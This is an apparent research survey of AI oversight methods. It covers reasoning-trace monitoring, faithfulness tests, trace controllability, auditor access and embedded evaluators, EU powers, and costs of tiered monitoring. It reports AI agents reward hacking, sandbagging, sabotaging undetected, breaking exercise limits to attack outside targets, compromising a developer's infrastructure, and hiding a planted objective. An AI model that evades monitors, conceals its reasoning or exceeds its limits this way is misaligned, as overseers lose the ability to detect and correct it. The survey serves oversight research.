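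Matlin and colleagues present no new experiments, and say their position fails if selection rules derived from attribution do not beat cheaper ones on new text at equal total cost. Safety may justify spending more than a small gain in average performance would, since one missed failure can do serious harm. Even so, influence estimation would have to give better warnings about a fine-tuning dataset than persona vectors, which need only a quick pass over the data, and than fine-tuning a copy of the model and testing it.

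## Do reasoning traces predict behaviour, and will they stay readable?

Reading a model's reasoning trace is usually a good way to find out what the model is doing in that run, and mostly works better than watching its actions alone. There is much less evidence that today's traces help predict what a model will do in new situations. Traces may also become less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model since September, is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its traces.

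### Predicting behaviour in the same run

Much of the case for trace reading comes from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used monitors to look for this in frontier models' coding work. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitors caught it with high reliability. One reason is that misbehaving models often state their intentions outright. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

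OpenAI's suite of 13 monitorability evaluations, in 24 environments, covers a wider range of behaviour. Its intervention tests, described earlier, concern the effect of a changed prompt. Its process tests concern how the model solved a problem, and its outcome-property tests concern the result, such as whether the model's code cheats.

The main score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor flags (the TPR) multiplied by the share of negative cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and 10% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

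Intervention tests need an extra step, because nobody can see which individual answers the change caused. Suppose a hint raises the rate at which a model gives the hinted answer from p₀ to p₁. The share of hinted answers that depend on the hint is then at least

```
R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁
```

The TPR becomes the share of hinted answers for which the monitor reports an influence, divided by R and capped at 1. If the model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 60% with it, at least two-thirds of the hinted answers depend on the hint. A monitor that reports an influence in 30% of them has a TPR of 0.30 ÷ (2/3) = 0.45.

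In December 2025, OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable". In almost every setting, a monitor did far better when it could read the trace than when it saw only the actions and final answers, and longer traces gave higher scores. The clearest exception was a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where scores were very low.

How much the reasoning trace helps a monitor depends on the misbehaviour. The monitor can often recognise a highly destructive action, such as deleting important data, without seeing any reasoning. Sandbagging is harder to detect from actions alone because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake.

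These tests measure detection in artificial settings. As models misbehave less often in such settings, researchers have to rely more on tests with harmless tasks. OpenAI considers it an open question how well those tests predict real failures.

### Predicting behaviour in new situations

A trace could help with forecasting if it revealed a goal or habit that would also affect the model's behaviour elsewhere. Korbak and colleagues think this is possible. Traces often show when a model is pretending to have goals that people approve of, so a developer might learn about a bad goal before the model acts on it. The "bad boy" persona in the traces of OpenAI's o3-mini, described in the first section, is a more specific clue, since a persona could affect many kinds of answer.

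This evidence is thin because researchers in neither case wrote down a forecast based on the traces and then tested it on new kinds of input.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that shows why such forecasts would be difficult. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra hard hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. In a group of runs where such attacks were especially likely, Astra always considered in its traces what the exercise allowed but often broke the limits anyway, so a reader could not have told from those traces whether it would respect them.

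The wording of the task was more informative. Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

Traces can already help forecasting in a more modest way, by showing when a test result may not carry over to real use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's traces mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but because of this awareness and the short testing period, it did not treat the result as substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere.

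OpenAI also checked whether test awareness affected one of its own forecasts. The company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools to estimate how often Astra would misbehave in real work. Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model's trace showed awareness of being tested. Awareness stated in the traces therefore does not explain the improvement, but this check can't detect awareness that the models didn't write down.

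### Hints that models do not mention

A trace is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning that led to the answer. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested this on Claude in 2025. They collected multiple-choice questions that Claude got wrong, then asked them again with one of six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If Claude now answered correctly, they assumed that it had used the hint, but they found that the trace often left this out.

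In a later study, Anthropic found that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test and got 74.8%. It suggests three reasons for the difference: its hints were more explicit, its judge accepted a broader range of statements as an acknowledgement, and the model may have been updated between the two studies. A faithfulness rate therefore means little without the details of the test. Even in the 2026 test, the model failed to acknowledge the hint in about one in four of the answers it influenced.

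Some researchers object to the test itself. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can leave out a hint without being unfaithful, because a model's internal computation doesn't translate neatly into a step-by-step account. Guan and colleagues point out that a model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can supply that step can still follow the work. They care about omissions only when these would stop a monitor from recognising the behaviour in question.

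METR tested whether traces meet this lower standard. It used hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are difficult to guess, and wrote 131 clues ranging from obvious to complicated. It counted a clue as requiring a trace if a model gave the right answer a probability of 1% or less when it had to interpret the clue without writing a trace. It accepted a trace as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out.

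METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that models could use only by reasoning in a trace, and found only three in which the model plausibly did neither. With easy clues, models often failed to mention the clue, but a second model could usually tell from the trace and answer that they had used it. Across all clues, this detector caught 99.3% of clue use and correctly found no clue use in 96.2% of runs without a clue.

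The detector's error rate would still be a problem in practice. It wrongly flags 3.8% of innocent runs, which would mean about 38,000 false alarms per million innocent runs. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often than usual. The results did hold up under modest attempts to make the models hide their reasoning.

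METR's replication on Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Anthropic's results within the margin of error, so the dispute is mainly about which cases matter for safety. The original hints were so simple that the models could use them without any written reasoning. METR argues that many dangerous activities, such as secretly planning sabotage, are complicated enough that a model would benefit from writing its reasoning down.

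### Why necessity matters

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might reveal its reasoning in a trace. It may tend to write down thoughts it could have kept in its activations, or the task may be too hard to do without writing. The second reason is more dependable, because further training could remove that tendency without making the model worse at its task.

While a transformer produces one token, information passes through its layers only from first to last. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only through a token that the model has written, so any sufficiently long series of steps, each depending on the one before, must pass through the text. People can usually understand this text because the model learned to use words from human writing, but nothing in the architecture guarantees that the words will keep their ordinary meanings.

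In October 2026, Bürger and colleagues showed that a monitor can miss an important influence even when the model needs the trace to reach its answer. They tested four open models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families on difficult tasks, including medical diagnosis. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without a trace, so the trace could not have been justifying an answer the model had already reached. Then they compared the model's answers with and without one fact about the patient, and calculated R as above.

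The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the traces almost never mentioned either. The conclusion depends on assuming that any fact with a measurable effect on the answers was important enough to mention in a good trace. To make this more plausible, Bürger and colleagues ignored effects of eight percentage points or less.

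They propose four levels of necessity. The table uses their example of a monitor checking whether a patient's age affected a diagnosis.

| What the model needs the trace for | Example | How well monitoring has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diagnosis is easy enough to make without writing | Earlier studies found failures |
| The answer, but not the influence of age | The model must convert laboratory values step by step, but can take age into account separately | Bürger and colleagues found failures |
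| The influence of age too, though it may be spread thinly | Age slightly biases reasoning about other things | Bürger and colleagues found failures |
| Several steps in a row mainly about age | The model must work through what the patient's age implies | Nearly perfect in an earlier experiment that probably belongs here |

METR's harder clues probably belong in the last row too, because a model needs several steps to decipher them. This would explain why METR's results were so much better.

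If this is right, a monitor is more likely to catch a complicated plan than a bias, and traces would be less useful for predicting emergent misalignment. GPT-4o gave its malicious answers without writing a trace, so a reasoning model with a similar persona might not need to mention it in its trace.

### Pressures that could make traces less useful

Emmons and colleagues developed a prompt for rating how readable and complete reasoning traces are, and the traces of several frontier models scored well on it in 2025. They measured only default behaviour, and say developers also need to test models that are trying to evade a monitor.

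Korbak and colleagues explained in a July 2025 position paper why good results like these might not last. They came from competing laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from government and academia. They were especially concerned about training that rewards or penalises the trace itself. If a grader penalises every trace that mentions cheating, for example, the model may learn to stop mentioning it without learning to stop cheating. Even training a model to write shorter or more polite traces could make them less informative.

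The pressure can also be indirect. The same weights often produce both the trace and the final answer, so training the model to give pleasing answers may change how it reasons in writing. Developers also use monitors to find and repair training tasks that reward cheating. Over several rounds of training, this could favour cheating that the monitors don't detect.

Reinforcement learning might make traces drift away from readable language even if no grader sees them, because it rewards only the result. OpenAI looked for this drift in two of its large training runs in 2025. Monitorability rose in the early steps and did not meaningfully decline later, though two runs cannot show what would happen with much more training.

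A change in architecture could remove the need for a trace. Researchers have built models that do extended reasoning in their activations before they write anything, which they call latent reasoning. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when making decisions. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint if training had made the traces less informative. They would accept less informative traces in some cases, since some training on the reasoning itself might make models substantially safer.

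### How far models can control their traces

A model can deliberately hide its reasoning only if it has some control over what it writes in the trace. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of this ability. The test has over 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters. Controllability is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

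The 13 models tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. In one kind of task, a model has to reason about a problem without using an obvious word, such as "chromosome" in a genetics question. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the accompanying paper, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed this only 5% of the time. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

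Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced it. Reinforcement learning lowered the score of one small open model more than tenfold. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

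They soon rose. The table gives the results OpenAI published in September for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The comparison uses traces of similar length because longer ones are harder to control.

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra's control also increased during reinforcement learning, whereas the small open model's had decreased. This removes one of the main reasons for thinking that models couldn't conceal a plan, although following an instruction about capital letters is very different from concealing one.

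### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI says its concerns about Astra's monitorability come largely from adversarial evaluations, in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors. In these tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that the company's monitors missed or did not treat as urgent.

However, the system card also shows a decline when nobody asked Astra to hide anything. On the ordinary monitorability tests, monitors that saw only the trace scored lower with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. Monitors that saw both the trace and the actions also generally did worse. This is mainly because Astra writes shorter traces, which are sometimes empty and often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. In three environments, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal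 length.

It remained in two others. One tested whether a patient's stated opinion affected Astra's answers to health questions. The opinion changed the answers overall, but the reasons in each trace seemed unrelated to it. Bürger and colleagues found much the same with medical diagnosis in open models.

Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. In two environments, this was a real improvement, because Astra's answers more often acknowledged the information that had influenced them. OpenAI doesn't regard most of the other large gains as meaningful. In the sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor with full access caught nearly all the attempts, although it was designed without much concern for false alarms. The decline is therefore most worrying for behaviour such as sandbagging, where the actions reveal little.

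Astra can also do much more without writing a trace. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can do this way, measured by the time a person would need, may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument that models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. The models METR tested in 2025 needed a trace to use some clues that Astra might be able to use without one. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so tasks that are still too hard to do without a trace should remain easier to monitor.

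OpenAI has not established why Astra has greater control over its reasoning traces. It is fairly confident that no grader put significant direct pressure on the traces, and quite confident that changes in architecture are not the explanation. Some people are not convinced that architecture can be ruled out, because Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, which passes activations through some of the same layers several times before the model writes a token. This resembles the latent reasoning that Korbak and colleagues warned about. OpenAI has found that control over traces rose together with the ability to work without them, but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

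The decline also makes it harder to compare successive models. OpenAI's forecast that Astra would take about half as many seriously misaligned actions as Sol relies on a monitor's judgement, and monitors generally detect less of what Astra does. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The monitor is less likely to miss actions such as deleting a user's data, which are visible without reading the reasoning trace, than deception or deliberate underperformance.

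## What must an outside auditor be given?

An outside auditor would need the raw traces to check OpenAI's account of Astra's reasoning, and ordinary customers don't receive them. Circuit analysis and influence estimation require material that developers guard even more closely. Auditors rarely get everything a method requires, so it matters how much they can learn from partial access.

### Access by method

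An auditor can do circuit analysis without a copy of the weights if the developer provides hooks, which are points in its software where outside code can read activations, request gradients and change values while the model runs. The auditor needs to change values because interventions are the main way to check whether an attribution graph is right. If the developer has a transcoder, borrowing it would avoid most of the cost.

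Influence estimation requires gradients for the query and for every candidate document, so the auditor needs the training data as well as the model. Saved checkpoints help recover influence from early in training. The exact method from Ilyas and Engstrom also replays the training run, so the auditor needs the order of the data and the optimiser state (the running averages the training algorithm keeps for each weight).

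Trace reading needs the raw trace, but many commercial interfaces return a summary or nothing at all.

| Method | Full access | Partial grant | What the auditor can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit analysis | Weights or hooks, plus a transcoder or the means to train one | Activations only | Train probes and autoencoders and compute persona vectors, but not test causes |
| Circuit analysis | As above | Developer runs the requested graphs and interventions | Test specific ideas about a mechanism |
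| Circuit analysis | As above | A smaller open model instead | Study mechanisms that may not exist in the target |
| Influence estimation | Gradients and training data, ideally with checkpoints and optimiser state | Data without gradients | Search by word or meaning, or calculate scores on a proxy model |
| Influence estimation | As above | Gradients without data | Score documents that the auditor supplies |
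| Influence estimation | As above | Developer runs the queries | Read the top-ranked documents |
| Trace reading | Raw traces and actions | Summaries | Find whatever the summaries keep |
| Trace reading | As above | Actions and answers only | Spot destructive actions, but probably miss sandbagging |
| Trace reading | As above | Developer runs the auditor's monitor | Count alerts and read selected cases |

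Two of these forms of partial access would be enough for a forecast. An auditor who has only activations could use persona vectors to screen a proposed fine-tuning dataset, and one who has gradients but not the training corpus could run the influence test suggested earlier for the insecure-code examples.

When the developer runs the queries, the auditor has to trust the developer to use the right model and return all the results. The auditor could include some queries with known answers, which would catch careless mistakes but probably not deliberate deception.

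### Working from a proxy model

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, measured what an auditor loses by using a substitute for the real model to calculate influence. They trained proxy models on the same data as a target and used TRAK to calculate influence scores for each proxy. They calculated the linear datamodeling score (LDS) by retraining the target on 50 random subsets of the data. They also tried distillation, training a proxy to imitate the target's outputs. An auditor could do this without the weights if the developer's interface returned output probabilities.

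The table gives some of the results. The first proxy for each target has the same design as the target, so it represents a perfect guess.

| Target | Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS | LDS with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (text) | GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2 (text) | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| GPT-2 (text) | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 0.03 | 0.104 | 0.100 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | The same | 1.00 | 0.458 | 0.456 |
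| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 | 0.454 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.287 | 0.300 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | ResNet-9 | 1.00 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | ResNet-9-Small | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 | 0.105 |

Proxies with a similar architecture often did nearly as well as a perfect guess. DistilGPT2 lost less than 3% of the score. But size sometimes mattered. The smallest GPT-2 proxy lost 38%, and the music model with three extra layers lost 37%. ResNet-18, whose layout differs from the target's, lost 69%. Distillation made little difference, probably because two models can give similar outputs while their gradients differ.

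The text scores were already low. On the same assumption as before, a drop from 0.169 to 0.104 reduces the chance of ranking two retrained models correctly from about 56% to 53%. The GPT-2 target had only 124 million parameters and 4,656 training examples, so the drop in score on a frontier model could be quite different.

The experiments assume that the auditor has all of the training data. Zhang and colleagues note that lacking the data is a bigger problem than lacking the model, because the aim is to score individual training examples. An open model trained on a different corpus is therefore a poor substitute, even if its architecture is similar.

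Scores calculated on GPT-2 before fine-tuning predicted the effects of the fine-tuning data slightly better than scores calculated afterwards (LDS of 0.182 versus 0.161). If this holds for larger models, an auditor might need only the starting model and the proposed data to forecast the effects of fine-tuning.

### The auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes the best-known direct comparison of different kinds of access, an experiment at Anthropic. The organisers trained a language model to have a hidden objective, then gave four teams of researchers three days to find it.

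The objective was to do whatever reward models (the automated graders in reinforcement learning) would score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. The organisers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in these graders, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of the flaws and to avoid admitting its objective. The model also exploited flaws left out of this second stage, so it seemed to have learned the general objective rather than just the specific behaviours it was trained on.

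Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and read its replies, and it failed. When the model behaved strangely, for example by putting chocolate in an unsuitable recipe, the successful teams could search the training data for a related word, and this led them to the invented documents. They also used sparse autoencoders to look for training documents that activated the same features as suspicious prompts. The features helped them narrow the search, but they learned why the model behaved as it did from the documents themselves. They did not trace whole circuits or calculate influence.

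Marks and colleagues also describe an attack that doesn't require access to the model's weights. The model had learned to withhold some information when it wrote as the assistant, but it could reveal that information when auditors made it write the user's side of the conversation. The attack requires control over the prompt format, which chat products don't normally allow.

The experiment supports giving auditors more than chat access, but it can't show whether weights or data mattered more, because each successful team had both. Only one team had neither, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. Data search also looked unusually powerful because some training documents came close to stating the planted objective. An objective that arose during reinforcement learning might leave no such documents. The teams knew there was something to find, and the experiment did not compare trace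 reading with the other methods.

A team that understood the objective could have predicted that the model would exploit a newly described flaw in a grader. That would have been a forecast of how the model generalises, but teams only had to identify the objective.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, investigated the Hugging Face attack mainly by reading reasoning traces. OpenAI gave them the transcripts with raw reasoning, answered their questions and let them run experiments. The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that they could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices.

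OpenAI first invited the METR investigators for two days, then asked them back twice, partly because they had pointed out that their set of transcripts was incomplete. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told the newspaper that they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on their last day there. The time auditors get on site can therefore matter as much as which files they are given.

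OpenAI also limited the scope of the investigation, which METR says excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told The Indian Express that the infrastructure incident was probably more important for judging how serious the episode was. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but the company allowed only thirty in the public version. METR says OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

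These terms were suited to finding out what the agents did, but not how training had made them likely to do it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data after serious incidents. Influence estimation might help to show how training contributed, as might retraining with some of the data removed.

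### Embedded evaluators in 2026

Most external tests have used the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

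Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive this access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

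Model architecture remains off limits, which would seriously hinder circuit analysis and influence estimation. An auditor who doesn't know how the layers connect can't write hooks for them and would have to rely on Anthropic's tools. They would also lack the information that mattered most for choosing a proxy in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four evaluators. The table combines their terms with those of METR's team at Anthropic. The details for OpenAI come mainly from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

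| Evaluator and developer | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, agent runs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with relevant code and datasets, available traces and rewards, and queries to intermediate checkpoints | Agreed claims, models and periods, and approved staff only |
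| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with raw traces from a handful of models and selected alignment tests | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals for monitoring and debugging training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms provide more for trace reading than for the other two methods. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what evaluators may receive, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. A team with all of these and enough chips could try all three methods, but OpenAI gives each evaluator only what its assessment requires.

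Goodfire's access comes closest to what circuit analysis requires. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company.

Apollo Research's access to intermediate checkpoints could be especially useful for prediction. Its researchers could study one checkpoint, write down how they expect a behaviour to change with further training, and test that forecast on the next checkpoint. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists a related aim, to find out whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their controls.

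Critics say that OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

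Good access also doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a list of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know which subjects were left out but have to trust METR about the evidence itself.

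Payment and business ties can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for an evaluation and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

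### What developers are protecting

The risk of theft is the strongest reason to keep weights inside the company. At 2 bytes per parameter, the 200-billion-parameter model from the cost comparison would take 400 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Giving the auditor hooks on a secure machine reduces this risk and still allows circuit analysis.

Raw traces and training records can contain trade secrets, and a competitor could train its own model on the traces. In its January 2026 brief on monitoring reasoning traces, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, does not recommend publishing them, because public scrutiny might push developers to make the reasoning look nice, which would make it less informative. That is not a reason to withhold traces from an auditor who sees them in confidence.

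Customer conversations and training documents can contain personal information. Excluding customer data protects privacy but prevents an auditor from checking forecasts against real use. For example, METR could not use such records to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 assists with misuse more often outside tests than in them. Removing names or letting Anthropic search the records might be enough for some of these checks.

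Influence estimation poses a particular copyright risk because its results are the training documents themselves. A ranked list of them could show that a developer used a protected work and that the work affected a particular answer. The New York Times is already suing OpenAI and Microsoft over its articles, and Zhang and colleagues mention compensating data providers as a possible use of influence scores. A secure room does less to reduce this risk, since a court might order the developer to hand over the results.

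Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, told The Indian Express that auditors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems despite similar concerns about intellectual property. Her comparison is a persuasive argument for giving auditors access on a company's premises, but the redactions at Anthropic show that the disagreement over publication is harder to settle.

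### Legal powers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply documents and other information. If these aren't enough to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 allows it to request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

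The phrase "technical means" in Article 92 could cover hooks for activations and gradients. The article doesn't mention training data or raw traces, so the Commission might have to obtain them through its general power to request information. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training content.

The Act also largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal research prototype the company did not intend to release, so it is unclear whether the Commission could have demanded access to it.

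In the United States, embedded evaluation still depends on voluntary agreements. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI over incidents including the Hugging Face attack. The lawsuit could force the company to disclose documents, but it would be a slow and unreliable substitute for an audit.

### What fully open models allow

Fully open models let researchers use all three methods without asking permission. OLMo 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, comes with its weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, and some versions write reasoning traces. Most other open models, including Kimi K2 Thinking, come with weights but not the full training data. Researchers can trace these models' circuits and read their reasoning, but can't search the original corpus for influential documents.

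A university group could use OLMo 3 for a comparison that is hard to arrange at a frontier company. Before anyone trained on a fine-tuning dataset, three teams could each use a different method to forecast how the model would behave after training on it. The group could then train a copy to see which forecast was right. Emergent misalignment varies considerably between models, so the most accurate method might not do as well on a frontier model, but the group could publish all of its evidence.

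## Can cheap trace reading decide when to pay for deeper analysis?

A lab can combine the methods by running a cheap check on every agent run, running a more expensive one on whatever the first check flags, and sending experts only the cases that remain. The monitoring systems at OpenAI and Anthropic already work roughly like this, but they usually end with a person reading a transcript. Circuit analysis or an influence query could take over at that point if the cheap check flags the right cases.

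### What three tiers cost

Let c1, c2 and c3 be the cost of checking one case at each tier. If the first tier flags a share p1 of all cases, and the second flags a share p2 of those, the expected cost is

```
cost per case = c1 + p1 · c2 + p1 · p2 · c3
```

If the tiers recognise shares r1, r2 and r3 of the real cases that reach them, the pipeline as a whole finds

```
share of real cases found = r1 · r2 · r3
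```

This can never be more than r1. A case that the first tier misses doesn't reach the others, however good they are.

Take the invented 200-billion-parameter model again, at $2 per H100-hour and $100 per expert hour. Suppose it completes a million runs a week, each with a 100,000-token trace, and ten of them contain serious misconduct. The detection rates below are also invented:

- The monitor, with 20 billion parameters, reads every trace for 0.44 cents. It catches 90% of the misconduct and flags 1% of innocent runs.
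- The recheck uses a model as large as the agent, which rereads each flagged trace and examines activations at 50 tokens, for about 6 cents. It keeps 80% of the real cases and 0.5% of the false alarms.
- An expert traces one output token in each remaining run with a capped attribution graph. This costs $364 in computing and $250 in labour, and the expert recognises 90% of the real cases.

| Tier | Runs checked | Real cases among them | Real cases kept | False alarms passed on | Weekly cost |
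|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 | 10,000 | $4,400 |
| Recheck | 10,009 | 9 | 7.2 | 50 | $600 |
| Expert with graph | 57 | 7.2 | 6.5 | – | $35,000 |

The total is about $40,000 a week, or 4 cents a run. Without the recheck it would be over $6 million, and a graph for every run would cost $614 million.

The pipeline still misses 3.5 of the ten cases. If the laboratory lowered the monitor's threshold so that it caught 99% of misconduct but flagged 5% of innocent runs, the experts would have to examine 258 runs instead of 57. The laboratory would find 0.65 more cases a week, at about $190,000 per additional case. Improving the recheck is a better use of money. If the recheck kept 95% of the real cases at ten times its present price, each additional case would cost about $5,000. This is a good reason to look for tools that cost more than a monitor but much less than a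 graph.

### Probes as a first stage

A linear probe, which uses the model's activations instead of its text, is the check that requires the least computation. It needs only a weighted sum of the activations at a token, which adds almost no work if the model is already running.

Anthropic has used probes to screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its first published system, which used separate language models instead. The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the protected model and raised its refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 ordinary conversations.

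*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) runs a probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations before using a small classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe selects exchanges for the second stage, where the system averages the probe's and classifier's scores. The combination could resist attacks better than the small classifier alone while using 100 times less computing. Because the first stage takes almost no computing, the formula for total computing reduces to p1 · c2, so a hundredfold saving implies that the probe passes on only about one exchange in a hundred.

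Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts the probe's classification when its score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends the cases in between to a prompted language model. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the language model and raises the cost.

These systems screen conversations for dangerous content, which is easier to define and to collect examples of than misconduct by an agent. Training a probe to detect sabotage would require examples, and synthetic ones might not resemble real sabotage.

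### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a pipeline that used internal features to choose which training transcripts people should read. The company trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Software then identified features for a list of concepts that included reward hacking, deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and awareness of being tested. Researchers added others they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

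The pipeline periodically sampled transcripts from post-training (the stages after pretraining) and recorded each feature's highest activation. It flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, removed those where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as a story about a deceitful character, and filtered the rest for concerning behaviour. Staff then read the worst clusters.

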